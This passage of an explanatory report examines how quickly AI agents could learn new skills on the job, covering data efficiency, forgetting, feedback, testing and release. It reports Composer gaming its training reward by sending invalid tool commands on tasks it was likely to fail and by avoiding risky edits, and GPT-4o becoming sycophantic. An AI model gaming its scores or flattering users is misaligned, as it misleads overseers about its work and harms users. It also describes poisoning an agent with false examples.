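The studies used very different numbers of examples. The last column shows how long the building firm would take to collect the same number at four a day, assuming its documents taught the agent as much as the examples in each study.

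| Study | Examples used | Length of sequence | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | One stated fact, expanded to 24 examples | 20 facts | Less than a day |
| Dong and colleagues, lessons | 15 to 50 games per round | Two or three rounds of one game | 4 to 13 days |
| Dong and colleagues, training | 1,280 or 6,400 game samples per round | The same | 320 or 1,600 days |
| Fallah and colleagues | 20 scenarios per group, 100 in total | Five groups | 5 days per group, 25 in total |
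| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | About 500 per stage in the first three tests | Three to six stages | 125 days per stage |

The firm would not have to wait 320 or 1,600 days. The second stage of Dong and colleagues' method needs situations for the model to respond to, but not the right answers, so the firm could use old invoices from its files. Only the first stage needs corrections of the model's mistakes, and 50 of those would arrive in less than two weeks.

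If the other delays match the first section's figures, a repair would take 30 days with 20 corrected documents, 50 days with 100, and 150 days with 500. The one day allowed for training is ample for a small model, because no training stage in the July study took more than an hour on eight chips, apart from the methods that compress context and the web-app tests, for which it gives no comparable figure.

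These results are evidence that training can fill a single, well-defined gap within weeks when there is a clear way to judge each attempt. They are much weaker evidence that a system can keep learning for months. An agent updated every working day would receive about 250 updates in a year, more than 12 times as many as in the longest sequence in the table. After 20 updates, O'Neill and colleagues' model had lost the use of more than half of what it had learned.

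Unattended updates would also need settings that work on new material. In the July study, the researchers had to choose the step size separately for different methods and tasks. At ten times the chosen step size, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model within about one stage. A developer can run several trials to find the right step size, but an agent that learns alone from one customer's documents would need to detect the damage and undo it.

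### Losing the ability to learn

A long series of updates can also cause loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. This differs from forgetting because a model could retain every old skill and still take increasingly long to learn each new one, or fail to learn it at all.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, who trained networks on long series of image-recognition and reinforcement-learning tasks. They found that networks trained with standard methods gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than a shallow network.

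A network may lose its ability to learn for several reasons. In some networks, a unit can get stuck at zero output for every input, which makes its gradient zero too, so training can't revive it. Weights can also grow so large that a step of the usual size makes little difference, and many units can end up computing nearly the same thing. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values.

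Resetting units frees capacity for new skills, but it could erase skills the model rarely uses, such as handling a kind of partial refund that comes up twice a year. Protecting the weights behind old skills leaves fewer weights free to change, which makes new skills harder to learn. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity trade-off.

It isn't clear how serious forgetting would be for a large language model that needs only small adjustments. These models have far more weights than the networks in such experiments, and a developer can always go back to an earlier copy. Sequences of three to 20 updates are too short to settle the question.

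### Architectures built to keep learning

Some researchers want to redesign the network instead of protecting an ordinary one. *Transformer* describes how the brain's hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in a model called Hope. Some of its parts update often and others only occasionally, so a new experience needn't immediately disturb the more general knowledge held in the slower parts.

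*VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, explains how the fast parts work. Each is a small memory that returns a value when given a key. As the model processes its input, it corrects each memory a little:

new memory = retention × old memory − step size × error × key

The error is the difference between the memory's answer and a target. In an ordinary network, the developer sets the step size and the data provide the target. In Hope, the memories help produce both, so the model learns during training how to update itself later.

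This update is also a gradient step, so it can still cause forgetting. Correcting the answer for one key changes the answer for another in proportion to the dot product of the two keys. Learning one lesson leaves another intact only if the model gives them sufficiently different keys. The credit note and the bill are on nearly identical forms, so the model would have to give the letter in the corner a lot of weight to tell them apart.

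Several of the tests in *Nested Learning* involve finding or using information in long documents, and performance depended on how many levels of memory the model had. These results are evidence of better learning from context, but they don't show that the model could learn a job over months and retain what it learned in the first week.

*The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) tests a more radical design in which each part of the network learns from nearby signals, rather than from one error sent back through the whole model. When trained on 15 kinds of text in sequence, this design forgot much less than a transformer of the same size that used a form of elastic weight consolidation, but the transformer was substantially more accurate. A model that has learned less has less to forget, so low forgetting is useful only if the model is also good at its tasks.

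*In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents a method that lets a model learn in sequence while its released file stays identical. Test results and safety reviews refer to that exact file, so any change to it makes them out of date. Compressed models store each weight as one of a few levels, and a small range of exact values rounds to each level. The method lets the weights change only within those ranges, so the stored levels stay the same.

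Most of the argument rests on measurements, one step has a mathematical proof, and another remains open. Even if every step holds, the model can behave differently while the file stays unchanged. The update is meant to change how the model acts, and the original tests didn't cover the new behaviour.

### Predictions, proposals and products

All the results so far come from experiments. Company leaders have made much larger claims. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In Transformer's report, neither statement came with a result that others could check. People inside a leading laboratory may well know of unpublished work, so their optimism is some evidence, but we can't learn from it how many examples a method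 needs or what the model forgets.

Other researchers have proposed designs they haven't yet demonstrated. The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes a March 2026 framework by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. One part of the system would learn by observing, another by acting, and a third would decide when to use each. The third part addresses the choice of what the model trains on and when, which people mostly make in the experiments above.

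Companies use the same vocabulary for more ordinary work. In January, Datawizz (2026) launched a product called Continuous Learning that turns customers' corrections, reopened support tickets and other signals into training examples. It tests each update against recent traffic before release, and the company stresses that learning doesn't have to run all the time. This could save a firm a lot of preparation, but the announcement includes no measurements of learning or forgetting. The product organises repeated fine-tuning, and the customer still has to deal with any effects of the new training on old skills.

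## Feedback, testing and release as limits on speed

An agent can learn from a mistake only if a person or program identifies it. Someone then has to collect enough of these cases, test the changed model and release it. This happens fastest where users judge every output as part of their work, as programmers do when a code editor suggests an edit.

### Code suggestions that users judge at once

Cursor Tab proposes an edit, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or carries on typing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains on these reactions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

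0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can collect data for the next. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor receives more than 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 million arrive in each round. The building firm handles four credit notes a day, so it would need about 17,000 years to reach 25 million.

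The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users accepted 25 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79, and reject 54 instead of 75. So the model seems mainly to have learned when to suggest nothing. That makes it less distracting, but it is a narrower gain than learning to write edits it couldn't write before. Users can also accept bad code, so GitHub's *The road to better completions* counts the characters that users accept and then keep, and reports 20% more of them with a new model.

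In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round takes about five hours, during which Cursor collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' reactions into scores, updates the weights, runs automatic tests and releases the result. Cursor measured the gain with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

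Only a company with many users could detect gains this small. If half of the old version's edits stayed in the code, and the 2.28% is a relative increase, the test would need roughly 30,000 edits from each version to distinguish the improvement from chance.

Composer also learned to raise its score without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, such as the program that reads files. Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted. Later, it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with simulated tasks. That is plausible for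 a company whose engineers watch the figures, but the building firm has only its clerk to notice a problem.

### Errors nobody reports and results that come late

Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models for other companies, wants to use this kind of learning for work outside programming. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reports that one of Trajectory's first customers is Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. When an assistant can't resolve a question and passes the conversation to a person, Trajectory's system uses that conversation to improve the model. This finds cases where the assistant gives up, but it could miss a confident wrong answer that the customer believes.

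The building firm relies on the clerk to find errors, and she has less reason to check the agent's work as it becomes more reliable. If she checks only one credit note in ten, the firm gets 0.4 corrected examples a day instead of four, so collecting 300 takes 750 days instead of 75. The agent could flag documents it classifies with low confidence for her to check, but this might miss a credit note that looks exactly like a bill.

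Longer tasks also delay feedback. Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result.

In the cases that worry Patel, such as lawsuits, the result can take years, and conditions may have changed by then.

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, a model could work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training would put what the model had learned that week into its weights. One such rating a week provides at most 52 bits a year, so nearly all the learning would have to come from the content of the sessions, for example through self-distillation. The rating would only determine which sessions were used.

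Fallah and colleagues trained an agent on 100 scenarios, using a program to check every attempt, which gave the agent a great advantage in feedback. They hope to replace that program with signals from the agent's surroundings and judgements by other models, and most jobs would need such a replacement.

### Users who reward the wrong thing

Random errors in feedback slow learning, but enough examples can average them out. Suppose the clerk marks each booking as right or wrong, and a fraction e of her marks are random mistakes. Each mark then carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the formula for the information in a pass or fail. If 10% of the marks are wrong, each carries at most 0.53 bits, so the agent needs nearly twice as many examples as it would with perfect marks. If 25% are wrong, it needs more than five times as many. But if people consistently reward the wrong behaviour, more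 feedback teaches that behaviour more thoroughly.

OpenAI ran into the second problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

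OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it largely measured whether people liked the answers, which was also what the new reward encouraged.

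The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the old model back about five days after the release began. That was quick, but OpenAI only had to restore weights it already had, rather than train the model further.

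ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and the cause took months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the rise to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Goblins also became more common in answers without that personality.

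OpenAI found the cause only after it had released GPT-5.4 and started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. The company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress it. The references to goblins did little harm, so a more serious fault would probably have received attention sooner. But diagnosing an error can take much longer than noticing it, and the calculation in the first section includes only the time needed to notice it.

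### False examples and private data

A method that learns from very few examples is also easier to mislead. Suppose the building firm's agent learns from the email it receives, and the supplier, who profits whenever the firm misses a credit note, writes to say that documents marked C are ordinary bills. One false message among the clerk's corrections will probably have little effect if the agent needs 300 examples to learn a rule, but it could be a third of the evidence if the agent needs only three.

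The developer could accept a new rule only after several trusted people confirm it. This makes an attack harder but slows learning, because the agent must wait for the other confirmations even if it understood the first one. The firm can do better by letting the agent learn only from the clerk. This would protect the agent from the supplier's email, but not from a dishonest or mistaken clerk.

Privacy concerns can prevent the developer from getting the examples at all. An invoice shows what a firm buys and how much it pays, and a model trained on many firms' invoices might reveal one firm's prices to a competitor. The developer could remove names and amounts before training, but software that does this automatically might also remove the supplier's name or the letter code, which the model needs to learn the rule. If a customer later withdraws its data, the developer can delete an adapter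 trained only on that data, but may have to retrain a shared model from an older version without those documents.

### One shared model or an adapter for each customer

| | One shared model | A separate adapter for each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a lesson | Any customer with the same problem | The customer who taught it |
| Who bears a mistake | Potentially every customer | The customer with the faulty adapter |
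| Where examples come from | All customers who allow it | That customer |
| What needs testing | One model per update | Each updated adapter |

With a shared model, the supplier's 2,000 hypothetical customers would together provide 300 examples within about an hour. But a lesson that is right for one customer can be wrong for another. A different supplier might use C for a delivery charge, and a shared model that learned the rule too broadly would misread that supplier's bills. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes a similar point about personality, noting that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

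Patel wrote that online learning had so far taught the same thing to everyone, because one user's sessions don't provide enough data. Trajectory's service is a partial exception because it trains a separate model for each customer. MediaPost reports that it does this weekly and aims to update every hour or after every interaction. By November 2026, the legal AI company Harvey and the finance AI company Rogo were using the service, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Both companies serve many users, so each can pool far more examples than one building firm. Cursor is also looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations.

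Adapters take little memory. A model with 100 billion weights needs 200 GB at two bytes per weight. In the earlier LoRA example, the adapter had about 0.8% as many numbers as the matrix it modified. At that ratio, each customer's adapter would take about 1.6 GB. Adapters for 1,000 customers would need 1.6 TB, compared with 200 TB for 1,000 full copies of the model. The customers can also share the chips that run the main model.

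A full copy for one small firm would be wasteful because it would occupy three H100 chips that would be idle most of the time. The chips would cost nearly $140 a day at the price implied by the first Slowrun entry.

Frequent updates also make it harder to keep answers fast. Many services speed up their answers with a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks those predictions together. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, explains that the predictions become less accurate as the main model changes, so each new version needs a matching draft model. If 1,000 customers each updated their adapter once a week, the developer might have to train 1,000 draft models a week or give some customers slower answers.

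### Testing a model that keeps changing

Any update can make earlier test results out of date, because the model may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the new training. This happened when the reward for one personality spread mentions of goblins elsewhere. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The company promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers. These steps could make releases safer, but they take longer than automatic tests.

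OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Composer's five-hour cycle allows up to 1,750 updates a year. In the two days that OpenAI spent monitoring its update, Cursor could have released nine more versions of Composer. Cursor's engineers would then have had to work out which version caused the problem.

Trajectory's customers choose which data enters training, and each update has to pass their tests and approval process before release, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*. For a small firm, those tests can take longer than the learning. To be 95% sure that an agent makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of credit notes, the firm needs about 300 test documents without a single error:

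0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Collecting 300 new credit notes at four a day takes 75 days, even if the agent learned the rule from three. The firm could avoid most of this wait by testing on old credit notes that the clerk had booked correctly, as long as the agent hadn't trained on them. It could also settle for showing that the error rate is below 5%, which takes only about 59 credit notes, or 15 days.

Human review can also take longer than the change itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. This took a few hours on one chip, and the best edit raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers want a person to approve every model changed this way. Nobody seems to have replicated the result yet, but if the method works,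 approval could easily be the slowest step.

Governments have delayed access to some of the most capable models by weeks. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June, after researchers found a way around its safeguards. The model returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Under an executive order from the same month, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 for a few weeks at the government's request, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026).

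These delays affected new flagship models, not updates to a bookkeeping agent. A developer that waited 30 days before every update could release only about 12 a year, so frequent updates need different rules. The European Union's AI Act has one possible approach for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once those rules apply, a provider must have a system assessed again after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This suits a developer that can say in advance what its system will learn and how far its behaviour may change, but it is less useful for adding a skill that nobody expected to be missing.

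### Three gaps with the same learner

The sum from the first section shows how much a better learner would help in different situations. In each case below, training takes one day, and the better learner needs 100 examples instead of 10,000. All figures are invented.

A coding agent keeps using an outdated command. Software tests reveal the problem within a day. The agent can practise on copies of the same project, making 100,000 scored attempts a day. Testing and release take five days.

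A firm has its own procedure for approving expenses, and its staff correct 100 cases a week. They notice the gap after a week, and testing and release take two weeks.

A large wholesaler's agent decides which customers may pay six months after delivery. It makes 10,000 decisions a week, but the wholesaler learns which were wrong only when customers fail to pay. After training a new version, the wholesaler tests it on real decisions, waits another six months for the results, and then spends two weeks on other checks and the release.

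| Gap | Noticing it | Waiting for 10,000 examples | Waiting for 100 examples | Training, testing and release | Total with 10,000 | Total with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated command | 1 day | 0.1 days | Under 2 minutes | 6 days | 7.1 days | 7 days |
| Expense procedure | 7 days | 700 days | 7 days | 15 days | 722 days | 29 days |
| Six-month credit | 182 days | 7 days | 0.07 days | 197 days | 386 days | 379 days |

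Data efficiency is the main limit only for the expense procedure. If the learner needs 10,000 examples, staff would have to correct cases for 100 weeks, and the firm might change the procedure before they finish. If it needs 100, they would finish in a week. Cutting the requirement to ten would save just over six more days, and most of the remaining time would be spent noticing the gap, testing and releasing the update.

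The coding gap closes in about a week with either learner. Faster automatic testing would help most there, as it does in Cursor's five-hour cycle.

The wholesaler could save about six months by testing the new version on old decisions with known results, but those records don't show whether the customers it refused would have paid. It could also use an earlier sign of trouble, such as a customer asking for more time after a month. That would help it notice problems and test the new version sooner, although some customers who ask for more time still pay, and others default without asking.

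A smaller wholesaler that makes only 100 credit decisions a week would have to wait for enough examples as well as for their results. It would take 1,079 days with the learner that needs 10,000 examples and 386 days with the one that needs 100.

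## Whether a much better learning method could arrive soon

With a learning method that needed 100 examples instead of 10,000, the agent would have learned the expense procedure in a month rather than two years. Nobody has yet demonstrated a method that efficient across ordinary office jobs. Forethought expects AI systems to discover one soon after they match people at AI research. Other researchers expect it to come from a new architecture or from studying the brain, and some think developers can manage without it.

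### How AI researchers might find it

Forethought's argument of September 2026 has five steps:

1. AI systems become as good at AI research as people.
2. They speed that research up, even though the supply of chips grows slowly.
3. The faster research produces a learning method that needs no more data than a person does.
4. The method works on real jobs as well as on digital practice tasks.
5. Companies gather the data for most jobs within months.

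The process starts when AI systems alone could make a year's worth of progress at a company as quickly as human researchers could without any AI built after 2020. Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could delay this point significantly. Developers have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the researchers' work.

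At that point, people and AI systems together might do ten times as much research as people alone. Progress wouldn't be ten times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Forethought attributes about half of progress to labour, so a tenfold increase in labour speeds it up by

10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

Software would improve about three times as fast, and AI as a whole about twice as fast. The pace could then keep rising, because better software allows more research on the same chips.

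Forethought argues that problems with data would slow this down. The first AIs to do research will probably match people by being fast, numerous and well read, while still generalising less well and needing more examples. They will understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about it. A technique they invent won't have such material, so they may drop below human level again when they try to build on it. They can write their own tutorials, but a handful won't be enough, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax.

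Better training data will also be harder to get. Developers now improve their data largely by paying experts or by turning human-built software into practice tasks. Once AI systems are better than the experts, the systems will have to construct better examples themselves, for instance by working on a problem for much longer than usual. Forethought thinks they can, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

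Forethought would be surprised if these two problems more than doubled the length of the process, and doesn't think they would stop the acceleration. In its example, two stages that would have taken four months and one month take six months and six weeks instead, so the second is still much shorter. The example assumes that both stages slow down by the same factor. That may be wrong, but the second stage would take longer than the first only if the problems made it more than six times as long.

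A shortage of computation is a more serious threat to the argument. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Roughly, progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Forethought says that software might improve only half as fast if developers stopped enlarging their training runs, which would halve r, for example from 1.5 to 0.75. It accepts that this could plausibly prevent the acceleration. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make the worry more credible, because the largest gains in them depended on scale.

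One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter suggested that AI systems may need data-efficient learning in order to discover it. Researchers need good judgement about which experiments to run, and in a fast-moving field they have to form it from little evidence, which AI systems may not be able to do without the new method. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts of research with the least data, while AI systems would compensate for their weakness by testing constantly. That could work, but the early stages would then depend on how fast people can work.

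### From faster research to this particular discovery

Faster research doesn't guarantee that a much better learning method will arrive soon. If it would take 30 years at today's pace to develop an AI that learns from as little data as a person does, it would still take ten years with research three times as fast. The trends that forecasters extrapolate mostly measure savings in computation, and Forethought itself says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved. If it has hardly improved, there is no trend to speed up, and nobody knows how long the search will take.

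Data efficiency is at least a convenient target for such a search because a program can score a new method within an hour, as the Slowrun contest has shown. AI systems could therefore try thousands of ideas without waiting for people. Forethought lists four ways they could succeed: better training from scratch, better learning within the context window, practice data that a model makes from a few real examples, and a new kind of system. It is least sure about training from scratch. It thinks better learning within the context window will require models to carry forward internal representations instead of written notes, which today's models mostly can't do.

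But a low error on web text is a poor guide to whether a method can learn a job over several months. Forethought suggests developing methods on some digital tasks and testing them on very different ones. For example, a method developed on coding and mathematics could be tested on an online role-playing game, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system. A method that learned all three quickly would probably handle the building firm's accounts. It might still fail at deciding which customers to give six months to pay, because researchers would have to wait for the results or simulate them.

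Forethought also points out that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but turned out to work for string theory, although evolution wasn't aiming for that. Developers can aim for broad transfer and measure it as they go. The human example is a good reason to believe that general learning methods exist and that a method can work on a job it wasn't designed for. It is weaker evidence of how easy such methods are to find, since evolution ran for hundreds of millions of years and produced only one species that does string theory.

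### Getting companies to share their data

Many companies would have reason to withhold their data. If a company's advantage lies in what its staff know, training a shared model on their work gives that advantage to its competitors. Forethought replies that an AI developer could pay the company more than it ever expected to earn, perhaps in the developer's shares, because the resulting system would be useful across the whole economy.

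Forethought gives an example in which that deal fails. Three companies supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company is now the only scarce supplier and takes $4 of it. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they had before. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out. Everyone could gain from a joint sale, but no company wants to sell early.

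A developer could instead train a separate system for each company under an exclusive agreement, and Forethought finds this reply more convincing. The building firm's supplier would never see what the agent had learned. But the agent would have to learn from one firm's documents alone, so this solution depends more on the data-efficient method than pooling does. Forethought also concedes that staff may resist training their replacement and that companies run by people adopt new technology slowly. Overall, it guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the research speed-up. The guess has no calendar date because nobody knows when the speed-up would start.

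### Other routes to a better learner

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that today's systems leave most of the work of learning to people. Engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from predicting text to practising tasks, and write the scoring rules. A child does the equivalent by itself. They propose a design in which one part (System A) learns by observing and another (System B) learns by acting. System A provides compact descriptions of the world that make practice easier, and System B produces the experience that System A needs. A third part, System M, chooses between them based on signals such as surprise and uncertainty.

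Each part depends on the others, so it is hard to know how to start. Dupoux and colleagues suggest copying evolution. In an inner loop, a simulated agent lives a whole life, learning under the control of a fixed System M. An outer loop compares many such lives and adjusts the agent's starting design towards the designs that did well. Each life gives the outer loop only one data point, so the search would need millions of simulated lives. The simulated world would also have to run faster than real time while staying varied and realistic. They conclude that fully autonomous learning of broad scope is probably decades away.

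That conclusion is about a much more ambitious goal than filling a gap in bookkeeping skills. The essay is also less persuasive about what current designs can do. It proposes judging AI systems by how many attempts they need to learn a new video game. When the essay appeared in March, the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra played most of the levels in fewer moves than people, using an existing kind of model with better memory software. Dupoux and colleagues are right that a released model doesn't learn by updating its weights, but it can learn more through its context window than the essay suggests.

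Google's Titans, a 2024 design that Transformer describes, is a more modest change. It attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model, and the memory updates its weights whenever something surprising happens. It doesn't need an evolutionary search, but the developer has to decide how the memory learns.

Steven Byrnes expects a much better learning method to look more like the brain. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a LessWrong survey of researchers' opinions, summarises his view that about 90% of the brain starts out more or less blank and learns from experience, while the other 10% supplies inborn drives, such as curiosity, that steer the learning. A system built this way would learn in the same way throughout its life, with no separate training stage. Byrnes thinks it much more likely than not that people will eventually build one.

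The brain is strong evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible, since people have one, but we can infer little from it about when anyone will find such an algorithm. Neuroscientists haven't settled how much of the brain learns from scratch. If inborn structure contributes more to learning than Byrnes thinks, researchers will have more to discover than a learning rule.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed share his doubts about language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is always far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting itself. They therefore call synthetic data a big mistake, which puts them at odds with Forethought on one of its four routes. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the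 ideas behind continual backprop, which resets little-used units. But the experiments described earlier showed that networks using this method could still learn new things, not that they retained old ones.

### Managing with known methods

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI needs a new kind of learning to become very capable. In a comment on Patel's essay, he suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He expects developers to make up for today's models' weaknesses at this by building many practice environments, using a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and teaching a skill once for millions of copies of a model. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it can learn from as little data as the best human learners, and Forethought's argument puts the two in the same order.

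According to Transformer, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert told readers that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The policy writer Dean Ball gives an example of what this could look like. When he starts a project, Claude Opus 4.6 searches his earlier ones and warns him about a data-cleaning problem it found in one from two months before. *Perspectives on continual learning* also quotes Samuel Hammond, who argues that updating the weights adds little while developers keep releasing a better model every few months.

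These arguments apply less to skills that nobody can write down, such as a clerk's sense that an invoice looks wrong. Greenblatt's methods could teach that kind of judgement for common jobs, where an environment is worth its cost.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel (2026) argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that nothing is closing the gap. He doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly widened and improved their data. His evidence is that competitors catch up quickly. They can copy a leading model's outputs through its public interface, but not its developer's training tricks. He argues that catching up would be harder if the tricks mattered most.

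Distillation weakens that argument. If a developer found a secret way to train a model on a hundredth of the data, competitors could train on that model's answers and catch up without knowing the method. Fast imitation is therefore consistent with either explanation. Patel's main point still holds, because the published evidence on data efficiency comes mostly from small models and doesn't show a steady yearly gain.

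### A lifetime of computation

Greenblatt also compared the computation in a human life with that in a large training run. In his comment on Patel's essay, he put the first at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected developers to reach 10²⁷ soon:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

The lifetime figure works out to about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second over the waking hours of 18 years, roughly twice the speed of one chip in the first section's example. Ten thousand of those chips would perform the same number of operations in about 21 hours.

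Suppose a developer had a method that needed only as much data and computation as a person does. The developer could give a new system the equivalent of an upbringing in a day, using 0.03% of the computation in the large run. With all of that computation, it could train 3,300 systems in different professions, or one system with 3,300 times as much experience as any person. Text wouldn't run out, because 20 trillion tokens contain about as much language as 75,000 people encounter by adulthood. Patel adds that copies doing different jobs could combine what they learn, so one system would in effect learn every job at once.

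A method that matched people on both measures would therefore do far more than fill gaps. The building firm's agent could go through three months of a clerk's work, about 500 hours, in five days on eight chips. But a developer could also use the method to train systems with more experience than any scientist or engineer has, and Greenblatt thinks vastly superhuman AI would follow almost immediately.

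He concludes that as long as AI isn't vastly superhuman, one of the two conditions must not hold. Either AI systems still need more data than people, or they can match people only by using much more computation on each experience. The second possibility fits the data savings described earlier, since q0 used roughly 74 times the computation to learn from one-thirteenth as much text.

If matching human data efficiency took 1,000 times the brain's computation, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would cover only about three upbringings. Learning from three months of clerical work would take the eight chips 14 years, but learning from ten minutes' worth of corrections would take them less than two days. So a method that needs far too much computation to produce a superhuman scientist could still be practical for learning one supplier's form.

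The factor of 3,300 is very uncertain, because nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it takes to do what a brain does. The factor would fall to 33 if the brain does the equivalent of a hundred times more operations than assumed, and rise to 330,000 if it does a hundred times fewer. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which supplied the learning method. A million simulated lives of the kind Dupoux and colleagues describe, at 3 × 10²³ operations each, would use as much computation as 300 of the large runs. They propose starting with simpler lives in simpler worlds, which would take much less computation.

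### AI systems doing training research

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence on whether AI systems can already improve training methods. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips, and the shortest time wins. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, looked at the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Fairly simple changes, such as using a newly released software library, accounted for about 21-fold of this. But the contest also produced the Muon optimizer, which developers of much larger models later adopted.

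Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. The systems sped up calculations on the chips and adjusted training schedules, and one found that a setting had had no effect for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep. It cautions that recent records set by people alone look much the same, and that nobody has published how many attempts failed or how much the people guided the work.

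In July, METR ran its own test with agents working alone. It measured an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the human achieves more for the same money. Using interviews with two leading contributors and other estimates, METR estimated that a 1% improvement by people costs about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for chips and model use to try to beat a record of 85.56 seconds.

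| Model | Confirmed improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

At the human rate, Opus 4.8's improvement would have cost about $3,750. The horizons depend heavily on that rate, which METR calls highly uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1%, and $120 if they needed $1,000.

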